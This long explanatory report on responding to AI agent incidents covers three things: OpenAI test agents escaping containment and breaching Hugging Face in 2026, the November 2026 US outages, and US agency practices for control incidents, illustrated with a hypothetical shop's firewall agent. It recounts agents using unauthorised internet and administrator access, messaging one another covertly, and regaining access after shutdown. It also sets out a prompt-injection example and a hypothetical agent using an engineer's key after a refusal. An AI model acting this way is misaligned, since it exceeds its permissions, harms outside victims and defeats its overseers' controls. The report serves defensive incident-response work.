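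Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A provider that helped anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would also help attackers who made the same claim. Providers could verify security teams in advance and exempt them, but Lee argues that this is no substitute for a fallback model that the team has already tested.

Small companies may find this expensive. SANS suggests that they rent computing capacity for such a model and approve the arrangement beforehand to avoid negotiating a purchase during an incident. Renting is less private than Hugging Face's approach because another company handles the evidence. A team also needs to check an open-weight model for hidden behaviour before relying on it, which Hugging Face's team acknowledged it had not done.

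The shop's investigators might not have their requests refused by their AI assistant, because they would mostly ask about firewall entries and customer logins. But if they use the same AI provider account as the agent, revoking the agent's key could also disable their assistant. They should have separate keys and know how to search the deny list by hand.

### Warnings at OpenAI from May onwards

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the intrusion. In May, its agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Late that month, an internal team noticed the messages and also noticed that the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have.

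On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and identified the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The alert may have worried staff less because a test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking.

A week later, late on 4 July, the agents' constant activity brought down the package service. Responders found that an unauthorised user had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator access. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and built another message board.

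The responders had restored the service and closed one route but had not stopped the behaviour that led the agents to look for routes. The shop would make a similar mistake if it removed one of the agent's permissions and restarted it without finding out why the agent had blocked customers.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the messages. One team had seen such activity in May, and responders had identified the board in June. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". "Should have" fits the events better, because the June alert reached people who correctly traced its source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before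 Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

The agents' other intrusions also took days to come to light:

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained administrator access to OpenAI's package service | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | 9 days |
| Stored files in an account belonging to another company's customer | 9 July | OpenAI, by 20 July | about 11 days |
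| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | about 2 days |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Regained administrator access at OpenAI | 13 July | OpenAI, 19 July | 6 days |

Hugging Face stopped the agents' access within about two days despite the missed page. OpenAI had more information, including the agents' written reasoning, but was not checking that reasoning during these tests. It already used software to check agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

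That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods for reviewing agents' reasoning with hindsight, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would perform on a different kind of incident. An earlier page might not have been enough, given what happened on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders facing that decision to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under this rule, responders should have paused the June run, because the scanning was real.

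The pause may still come late. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone stops the agents. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour on average. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. An agent that blocks customers needs a much shorter limit than 30 minutes, since every minute of uncertainty extends the outage.

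### How two investigations became one

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, to ask as a customer whether its data was affected. It had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this enquiry under 16 July.

Investigators found the decisive clue while looking into something else. On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual requests involving accounts on OpenAI's package service. The investigators found that the agents had been using an outside storage account, preserved its files and discovered Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

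If the companies had compared these details on 17 July, they might have identified the source up to three days earlier. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the network name. The name alone would not have proved that OpenAI was responsible, since an attacker could have broken into OpenAI's server and used it as a relay, but OpenAI could have searched its records for the storage account. Even without these details, OpenAI had a reason to check its tests, because Hugging Face's public post described an autonomous agent that appeared to use a framework for security research.

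According to The Register, Reuters cited Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and others as suggesting that OpenAI took a week to discover what had happened. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained several unspecified inaccuracies, but OpenAI's own report dates the discovery to seven days after the intrusion ended and nine days after it began.

After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks again between 13 and 19 July and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. A victim can close its own systems, but it depends on the operator to stop the agents and identify every credential they hold. The operator needs times, account names and network addresses from the victim to find the right agents among many.

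The operator's records can also correct the victim's estimate of what it lost. Lee reported in July that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took no user data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) gives a later account in which the agents accessed five customer datasets that appeared to contain material related to the tests. OpenAI found that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories and that one agent had copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face had left room for such findings by saying in its first post that its assessment was incomplete, and other victims should do the same in their first notice to customers.

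Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why nobody was bringing charges against OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the internet in 1988. An operator that fears prosecution may hesitate to call its victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the intrusion, and told the public a day later. US agencies did not publish their advice on notifying victims and government until October 2026, after both disclosures.

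The shop's agent may also harm outsiders. If it blocks a payment company, that company sees failed connections but cannot tell why. When the payment company calls, the shop's support staff should search the agent's actions for that company's addresses before assuming the payment company is at fault. SANS recommends that response plans also cover the reverse case, in which a supplier's test breaches its customer, and specify whom to call and what to request.

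### Stopping every copy

OpenAI first stopped active ExploitGym runs. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from running at all, initially denied its research agents all outgoing network access and removed the package service from their environment.

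Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family, and they restricted access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another saved version that had been used little.

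A kill switch can therefore miss a running agent if nobody has a complete list of copies. OpenAI is now developing a tool to let responders halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. The shop's list would be shorter, but it should include any test copy of the agent that can still write to the shared deny list.

Responders must also remove whatever a stopped agent left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. At the shop, a scheduled job the agent created could likewise restore its blocks after someone switches the agent off. Before restarting anything, engineers should look for accounts, keys and jobs the agent created.

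### The evidence and the pause in training

OpenAI kept the research model's saved versions in restricted storage and removed other available copies. This stopped further use of the model but preserved it for investigators, who may need to run it again. The company also had records of the agents' reasoning and actions during the test. skybrian quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed the attack from the agent's logs on an outside sandbox, a rented environment for running code.

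Outsiders examined some of this evidence. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report gives independent evidence about the agents' behaviour during the intrusion, but it covers only 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late-May warning and the shutdown. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company it hired, validated key findings.

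Experts disagree about what needed fixing. Ciaran Martin of SANS said on the panel that the model did what it was told and had not gone rogue. In his view, testing and containment should have prevented it from doing so. OpenAI accepts that its containment failed but also describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intended. The company found that attempts to cheat and unauthorised messages between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

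An experiment by OpenAI supports Martin's emphasis on the setting. When the company ran the test with the instructions and control software from its products, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and because it changed the instructions and the software together, the comparison does not show which mattered more. The models may also still have the underlying tendency, since they behaved dangerously in another setting.

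OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company says the work delayed its research and cost a great deal.

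A company that rents its model cannot retrain it in this way. If the shop finds that its agent tends to block wider and wider ranges, it has to change the instructions, choose another model or withdraw permissions.

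## The US outages of November 2026 and the search for a cause

A team has to establish that an AI agent caused an outage before responding on that basis. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures at several large American organisations stopped email, grounded flights, delayed bank payments and cut off an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Officials and outside experts disagreed about whether attackers, AI or ordinary maintenance had caused them.

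### What failed

| Date | What failed | First explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and Teams, for nearly a day | Two software bugs, one of them months old |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications; the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | Too much data on the network, later traced to a new router |
| 16 November | Payments and online banking at JPMorgan Chase, for hours | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
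| 16 November | United Airlines' applications for pilots | A technical issue |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud, App Store and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | NSANet, which carries the NSA's classified information | Routine maintenance |

The Microsoft outage alone left 450 million people without their inboxes, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Other failures were small, such as United's, which lasted about 30 minutes by the same account and might have attracted little notice in another week.

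### An attack, rogue AI or hurried patches

People suspected a coordinated attack mainly because of the timing. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley doubted so many failures could be a coincidence. In the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, said it was statistically improbable that the outages were pure chance. He suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency, possibly AI.

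That argument depends heavily on how often such outages normally happen. Suppose 200 organisations are large enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one a year, independently of the others. About one week in five will have six or more outages. If each organisation has one every two years, the figure falls to about one week in 70. Anything that makes outages more frequent, such as faster patching, will produce more clusters, even if no single event connects them.

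Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress on 18 November that the outages were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thought the NSA outage looked like a failed update. In Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*, he reasons that Chinese hackers would either have destroyed the network or stayed hidden in it. His argument is about motive, so an intruder could still have broken something by accident.

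Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected to companies that ruled out an attack while admitting they didn't know the cause. He is right that the two statements are hard to reconcile, but a team can have evidence against an attack before it knows the cause, for example if the failure began when its own engineer switched on a new device. It should then report that it has found no sign of an attack so far and say which records it has checked. Each of the week's outages needs its own check rather than a general verdict, because an attack did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, according to a source cited in KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

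The case for rogue AI had the weakest support. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that he believed AI was responsible. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin relied on a technology contact he would not name, who theorized that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents individually unrelated. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He suggested that outside researchers might find evidence in public logs, but offered none himself.

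Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a different role for AI in a statement on 17 November. He argued that AI was finding vulnerabilities so quickly that companies and agencies had to patch many systems at once, which strained systems not built for that pace. He had spoken to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, and believed that neither a foreign actor nor runaway agents had caused the outages, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are ...* (2026). He saw no evidence linking AI to the grounded flights.

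The evidence for Warner's explanation is strongest in the NSA's case. On 21 October, the FBI, the NSA and CISA had told organisations to patch two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, or take affected systems offline. Clayton said some NSA systems had not come back up as expected after this patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several sources confirmed the link. It also reports that AI helped find the flaws.

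The evidence about the banks is second-hand. Warner's office linked their outages to botched patches, and the Washington Sun reported that bank executives had privately told Congress the same. JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug, which an FBI official traced to a software release earlier that day. These accounts are compatible if the release contained security patches, but the bank did not mention any in its public explanation.

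Even if Warner is right about the NSA and the banks, the available evidence indicates that AI agents did not cause these incidents, because people decided to install the fixes for the flaws that AI found.

### The finding on the grounded flights

The FAA published the most detailed official finding. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the preliminary analysis that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, presented to Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and gave up. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line across the network.

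Older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). That much traffic can look like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately overwhelms a system. Cloudflare's engineers also first suspected an attack in November 2025. In the FAA's case, the traffic came from a device that its contractor had just switched on.

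Marlin had complained that the FAA kept changing its story, blaming in turn a copper wire, a vendor, an overloaded network, a router and data problems. Bedford's account includes all five, so the early explanations were parts of one chain of events. Responders who announce each part as "the cause" will seem evasive even when every statement is accurate.

L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise still disagree about the fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the manufacturer, believes its device worked as the installer had configured it, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to read them at its headquarters since 14 November. On 2 December, Duffy asked for an independent investigation.

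The public explanations for the outages at JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and United remain too general for outsiders to check. Microsoft was more specific and attributed its outage to a bug introduced in July, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. The NSA outage has a probable cause, but officials have not explained why the patched systems failed to restart.

### Bad implementation or an unavoidable phase

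People who accepted the patching explanation disagreed about whether organisations could have avoided the outages. In Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), Amit Shah of the software company InstaLILY AI argues that the AI may find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the patch will break. The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. The shop's analyst has the same problem if a request to block an address doesn't show how many customers use it.

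Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase, and compares an outage to closing a cracked bridge before it collapses. He says staff have too many updates to test each one fully, and that attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying problems.

So many patches may well be unavoidable, and delaying them has become more dangerous. Google warned that attackers now use AI to examine software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it. But the November failures surprised the people who depended on the systems, whereas a road authority announces a bridge closure and arranges a diversion. A staged rollout might have limited the damage from a bad patch without delaying the whole repair for long.

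How long an organisation can reasonably delay a patch depends on who can reach the vulnerable system. A public web server may come under attack within hours. NSANet does not connect to the public internet, which suggests the NSA had more time to test the patch on a few machines first, though an insider or an infected device could still have exploited the flaw.

### Telling four causes apart

When the shop's customers can't log in, the team has to consider an attack, a faulty change by a person, an error by the agent, and an agent that somebody has manipulated. Four kinds of record help to separate them:

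| Cause | Change log | Identity behind the change | Network data | Agent's record of prompts and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | An unplanned change, or none if the attacker simply floods the service | A stolen or new account, possibly the agent's own key | A flood, or a login from an unfamiliar machine | No request that matches the change |
| Faulty human change | A release or a manual edit shortly before the trouble | An employee or the release system | Normal traffic until the change takes effect | No matching request, or new instructions from an employee |
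| Agent's own error | A block that the agent had permission to make | The agent, from its usual machine | Ordinary customer traffic from the blocked addresses | A matching request, based on genuine information that did not justify it |
| Manipulated agent | The same as for an error | The same as for an error | Perhaps odd requests or failed logins just before the block | A matching request that follows planted text or false data |

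The team can start by looking for changes made just before the minute when successful logins began to fall. If it finds none, it should search further back. Microsoft's older bug had been in place since July, and the FAA's contractor had first struggled with the router three weeks before the ground stop. Similarly, somebody may have rewritten the agent's instructions in the summer, with no visible effect until the first busy day of the Christmas season.

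Next, the team compares the change log with the agent's record. Suppose the log shows a new block at 14:02 under the agent's key, but the agent's record has no request at that time. Somebody else has probably used the key, although the record could also be incomplete. The comparison works only if the agent has its own identity. If it uses an engineer's account, the log will show the engineer's name whichever of them made the mistake.

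Stopping the agent provides another clue. If new blocks keep appearing afterwards, the team should look for an intruder, another copy of the agent or a scheduled job. If no more blocks appear, the agent was probably making them, but the team still doesn't know why.

An agent's error and an attacker's manipulation look the same in the change log, so the team has to read what the agent read. An attacker might put the sentence "security notice: block 203.0.113.0/24" in the part of a web request that normally names the visitor's browser. The agent then reads it in the traffic log and blocks the addresses. Engineers can test this explanation by replaying the case many times with and without the sentence, as in the experiment suggested for the PocketOS deletion.

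False data, such as a burst of failed logins that an attacker sends through a mobile gateway, is harder to recognise because it contains no instruction and the agent's reasoning may be sound. Network data can help, because customers who mistype their passwords usually try one account a few times and then get in, whereas an attacker's program may try thousands of accounts and rarely succeed. This pattern does not prove that the attacker wanted to provoke a block, since he may only have wanted to get into the accounts.

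The causes can also combine. For example, an employee may have raised the agent's limit from single addresses to whole ranges a week before the agent misjudged a range. The team should record both, because correcting only the agent's instructions would leave the wider permission in place.

### Why ordinary security alerts stay silent

Most security alerts look for signs of an intruder, such as malware, repeated failed logins or an account in use from an unfamiliar place. An authorised agent that makes a mistake produces none of these signs. The shop's agent signs in with its own key, from its usual machine, and makes the kind of change it makes every day. Tools that learn each account's normal activity and report departures from it may also miss the mistake, because this account routinely blocks addresses.

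A mistaken block is also hard to notice. The firewall refuses customers' requests before they reach the shop's servers, so the servers record no errors and may respond faster with less to do. The security dashboard may count the refused requests as stopped attacks. If the same agent sorts the alerts, it may dismiss a warning about the blocked customers because it has already classified them as attackers.

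### Alerts for wrongful blocking

The most direct alert counts refused requests from logged-in customers. A web application firewall can recognise these requests by the session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends after a login. An ordinary firewall can check only IP addresses, so a separate program has to compare the refused addresses with those customers used to log in during the past day. Attackers with stolen passwords would also count as customers, but the program can reduce this problem by counting only accounts with earlier paid orders. The alert could fire within a minute of a wrong block because customers' phones retry automatically.

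A fall in successful sign-ins or payments is a slower signal, but it works whatever the cause. Suppose the shop has 10,000 logins an hour and a block shuts out a mobile provider whose subscribers make 5 per cent of them. In five minutes, the shop would expect about 833 logins and lose 42, but the count typically varies by about 29 either way by chance. An alert on the total would need perhaps half an hour of data to be reliable.

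If the shop counts logins separately for each provider, it can notice the block much sooner. It would expect about 17 logins from this provider in two minutes, and the chance of seeing none if nothing were wrong is less than one in ten million. The method works less well if the block covers only some of the provider's gateways. The shop should count successful logins rather than failed ones, because blocked customers never reach the login page and so don't produce failed logins.

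An alert for bursts of rule changes by one identity can reveal the problem before customers complain. Like the caps on the agent's blocks, the alert should count addresses as well as entries. A real attack will also trigger it, because the agent is supposed to block quickly during an attack. If refusals of logged-in customers rise at the same time, the agent is probably blocking the wrong people.

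Another warning sign is the same rule appearing in several environments within minutes. This sign is useless if every firewall reads one central list, because correct blocks will also appear everywhere at once. In that case, the shop can check whether the blocked address has ever contacted each environment. If the address is blocked in the testing system but has never sent anything there, the agent had no local reason to block it, which suggests that it is applying its decisions more widely than its evidence supports.

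## The US agencies' practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on incidents in which an AI agent does something that nobody told it to do. That summer, OpenAI and other developers had reported that their models had escaped from test environments. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) groups ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new official term for AI. According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order requires agencies to use it in official communications and in documents other than statutes. The term therefore doesn't mean that a system is unusually capable. The agencies define an SI agent as a generative model with software that lets it use tools, a definition that also fits the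 online shop's blocking agent.

The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices "may also apply to deployers". CISA is thinking particularly of agents that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The shop only deploys an agent, presumably with a released model, so it will have to adapt much of the advice.

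A lawyer writing in National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed or deployed AI reasonably. The agencies say they are not giving legal guidance, but an insurer can ask the shop whether it follows the practices even without a court ruling.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define an SI control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

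An AI system causes a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. A control incident can fall outside cybersecurity, as when an agent makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery.

Suppose that the shop's agent blocks a mobile gateway, and thousands of customers lose access. The definition gives different answers depending on how the block came about:

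| What happened | Who directed the block? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent errs within its task: it mistakes the busy gateway for an attacker and uses a permission it has | The shop, which told it to block whatever it judged hostile | Probably not |
| The agent exceeds its task: the firewall program refuses the block, so the agent finds an engineer's key and enters the block itself | Nobody | Yes |
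| Planted text deceives the agent: an attacker hides an order to block the gateway in a web request, and the agent obeys | The attacker | No |

An error within the assigned task is the hardest to classify. According to National Law Review, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and here it did not. That reading fits the definition better. One could instead call the block uninstructed and a breach of implicit policy, since the shop asked for blocks on attackers, not customers, but then almost any costly mistake would be a control incident. The shop can make such cases clearer by writing its limits down. If its rules require an analyst's approval to block any address with recent customer logins, an agent that skips the approval has broken an explicit policy.

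The case of the agent that used an engineer's key clearly meets the definition of a control incident, because nobody directed the agent to use the key and it defeated a control. It would still count if no outsider noticed, since a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, along with the actions of a deliberately backdoored model. An agent that makes a block on an attacker's orders therefore falls outside the definition, even though the shop didn't want that block any more than the others. If the agent was refused and then took the engineer's key on its own initiative, that later step might still meet the definition. False data from an attacker contains no order, so a block based on it looks like an error within the task.

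The term "uninstructed" thus separates incidents by where the action originated, not by how much harm it did. All three agents lock out the same customers, and the team has to read the agent's records to learn which case it has. The simple error would still be an AI-induced incident under the categories Raunak and Cihon proposed in May 2026.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. For example, an engineer might discover that the agent can read a key to every firewall, although the agent has never used it. An organization that records only outages would not record this.

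### Preparation and detection

To prepare, a team limits what the agent can do (practice 1) and organises the people who will respond (practice 2). The agent gets only the access its task requires, and any network traffic it needs goes through a monitored gateway. Where possible, it works on single-use machines. The team also looks for ways an agent could keep itself running or contact other agents, and especially for any way it could copy its model's weights. The agencies tell teams to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a team cannot rely on a weakness being obscure.

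The agencies recommend a control policy that says how to respond to defined situations, and software that enforces it automatically. Both people and AI systems should try to defeat the controls before the team relies on them. The team should use AI systems for this only where they could not harm critical systems by going beyond the test, so the shop should not use them to test the production firewall.

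Practice 2 includes drills, criteria for judging severity and a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. Independent auditors should assess the controls, and work should start or resume only when senior leaders accept the risk. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each team has to devise its own.

For detection, a team following practice 3 defines what each agent may do and then monitors the model, the harness (the software around the model), the host machine and the network. The team can also plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches something outside its bounds.

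Under Practice 4, agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs, and the team should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. If the monitor is also a language model and the shop's agent copies an attacker's planted sentence into its reasoning, the monitor will read the sentence too and may obey it. A simple program that counts refused customers does not have this weakness.

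### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Operators should decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown. Under practice 6, the triggers are unintended activity, a control that fails, and a monitor that stops working or shows signs of tampering. A monitor outage can therefore stop an agent that is behaving correctly, because nobody can check it. The operator's systems should automatically end the affected runs and pause similar agents, which may have the same fault.

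An unnecessary shutdown mostly wastes time and computing power for a developer, but for the shop it removes a defence. An attacker who can crash the monitor could also use the rule to switch the agent off. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* says that stopping a model could disrupt critical services, and asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to do it. The security vendor Appgate is developing an automated kill switch that quarantines agents when they depart from their normal behaviour. But MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* says organisations could keep a person involved for mission-critical systems, to avoid shutdowns over false alarms.

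If the monitor fails, the system can automatically put the agent into read-only mode, which is better for the shop than waiting for a person. Existing blocks then stay in place until they expire, and the firewall's fixed rules still stop the most obvious attacks. A false alarm would reduce the shop's protection for a few minutes, whereas a delay during a real incident could lock out more customers.

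After the shutdown, the team revokes every credential that the agent accessed, including those it found on its own. The team also rebuilds compromised environments and removes any hidden code or communication channels that would let the activity resume.

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. If the agent runs on a single-use machine, as the agencies recommend in practice 1, its files may disappear unless the team keeps the machine. In practice 5, the agencies ask teams to preserve whatever the investigation requires, which may include the model's weights and earlier saved versions, the agent's environment, and the network logs. The logs need reliable timestamps and protection against tampering, and they should be complete enough to reconstruct each step, including the agent's reasoning and its requests to tools.

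The agencies also want teams to keep records of rejected requests. Suppose the firewall program refuses the agent's request to block a range of 256 addresses, and the agent then blocks the same addresses one at a time. The change log would show only 256 permitted blocks. Without the rejected request, the team would not see that the agent may have been working around a limit, and that an apparent error could be a control incident.

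A company that rents its model cannot save the weights, but it can record the exact model version, the settings, the instructions, the agent's memory and the traffic records the agent read, and ask the provider to keep that version available. It should also copy the deny list from every environment before unblocking anyone. A list of 50,000 entries at 100 bytes each is 5 megabytes, so copying it delays the repair by only seconds. Copying whole disks takes much longer and can wait until customers have access again.

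Investigators may use AI to read this material, but people should verify the key facts. Models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them, because a closely related model might have the same blind spots and accept the same bad inference. The team should also check similar agents for the same control failure.

Keeping so much evidence can conflict with a company's deletion schedules and privacy obligations, so National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these requirements before an incident. For example, the shop's traffic records contain customers' IP addresses, and an automatic deletion job may erase the records during the investigation.

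### Checks before an agent restarts

Practice 7 covers recovery. The team rebuilds the agent from component versions it has verified, including the harness, the tool settings and, for a model developer, the model's weights. The rebuild should also include the agent's memory. The team patches or reports any vulnerability that the agent exploited. Before the restart, it confirms that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanism and permission limits all work.

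The agencies suggest replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls not only work but would have caught it. For the shop, an engineer can send the agent's recorded requests to a test copy of the firewall program without running the model. The model might choose differently if it were run again, but the recorded requests stay the same, so the test shows whether a fixed rule refuses them or lets them through.

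The replay covers only the requests in the record. An agent that runs into the new rule may try a slightly smaller range or an IPv6 address, so the engineer should test such variations too. The replay also does not show whether the agent's judgement has improved. The shop may reasonably restart an agent that still makes mistakes if it knows that the controls will limit the effects of those mistakes.

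Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. For the shop, the record might include the risk that the agent can still wrongly block a single address for up to 15 minutes, and the name of the manager who accepted that risk. The team also writes an incident report.

When an incident happens during training, developers must also avoid reinforcing the behaviour that led to it or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions getting around a control, the model may learn to leave this out of its reasoning and still get around the control. A shop that rents its model does no training, so this part of the advice does not apply to it.

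If OpenAI had tried the agents' earlier methods against the network restrictions before resuming its cyber tests in July 2026, it might have found the route by which the agents soon regained internet access. However, agents can also find new routes.

### Whom to notify

The reporting stage has three practices, and a team should start them while the response is under way. Under practice 8, the operator notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. In the Hugging Face intrusion, this would include the outside customer whose storage account the agents used. The operator should also give affected companies' responders a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did.

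Practice 9 covers reporting to the government. Companies first make any reports the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. They can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to the NIST and NSA centres that worked on the practices. Those reports should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not only on which systems it compromised. Practice 10 asks companies to tell the public about incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate.

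Congress is considering making incident reporting mandatory. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* describes a bipartisan House bill that would require developers of advanced AI to report any loss of control to the Department of Homeland Security, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for non-compliance. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

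Legal advice may slow voluntary sharing. National Law Review notes that the agencies do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. It recommends that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. A company that follows this advice may hesitate to send a victim its transcripts, but it could decide in advance which facts it will always share, such as times, account names and network addresses.

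Practice 8 fits the shop's blocked customers poorly, because nobody compromised or exploited their phones. They still need to know that the fault is the shop's and when they can log in again. The shop should notify them, and any blocked payment provider, whether or not the event counts as a control incident.

### The victims' critique

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, argues in TechRadar that the practices leave victims exposed. He says the agencies neglect both the companies that agents harm and those that deploy agents, and that the definition excludes prompt injection. He also says the monitoring advice omits identity records, which show what each account, key or token did.

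National Law Review's summary of practice 3 supports the last point, since it lists no identity layer among the layers to monitor. A victim usually cannot see an attacking agent's model or harness. It may see only that a valid token read some files, in which case the identity record is its best evidence. Parnes's company could profit if more organisations worried about this gap, but participants in NIST's May workshop also discussed stronger governance of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use, according to ExecutiveGov.

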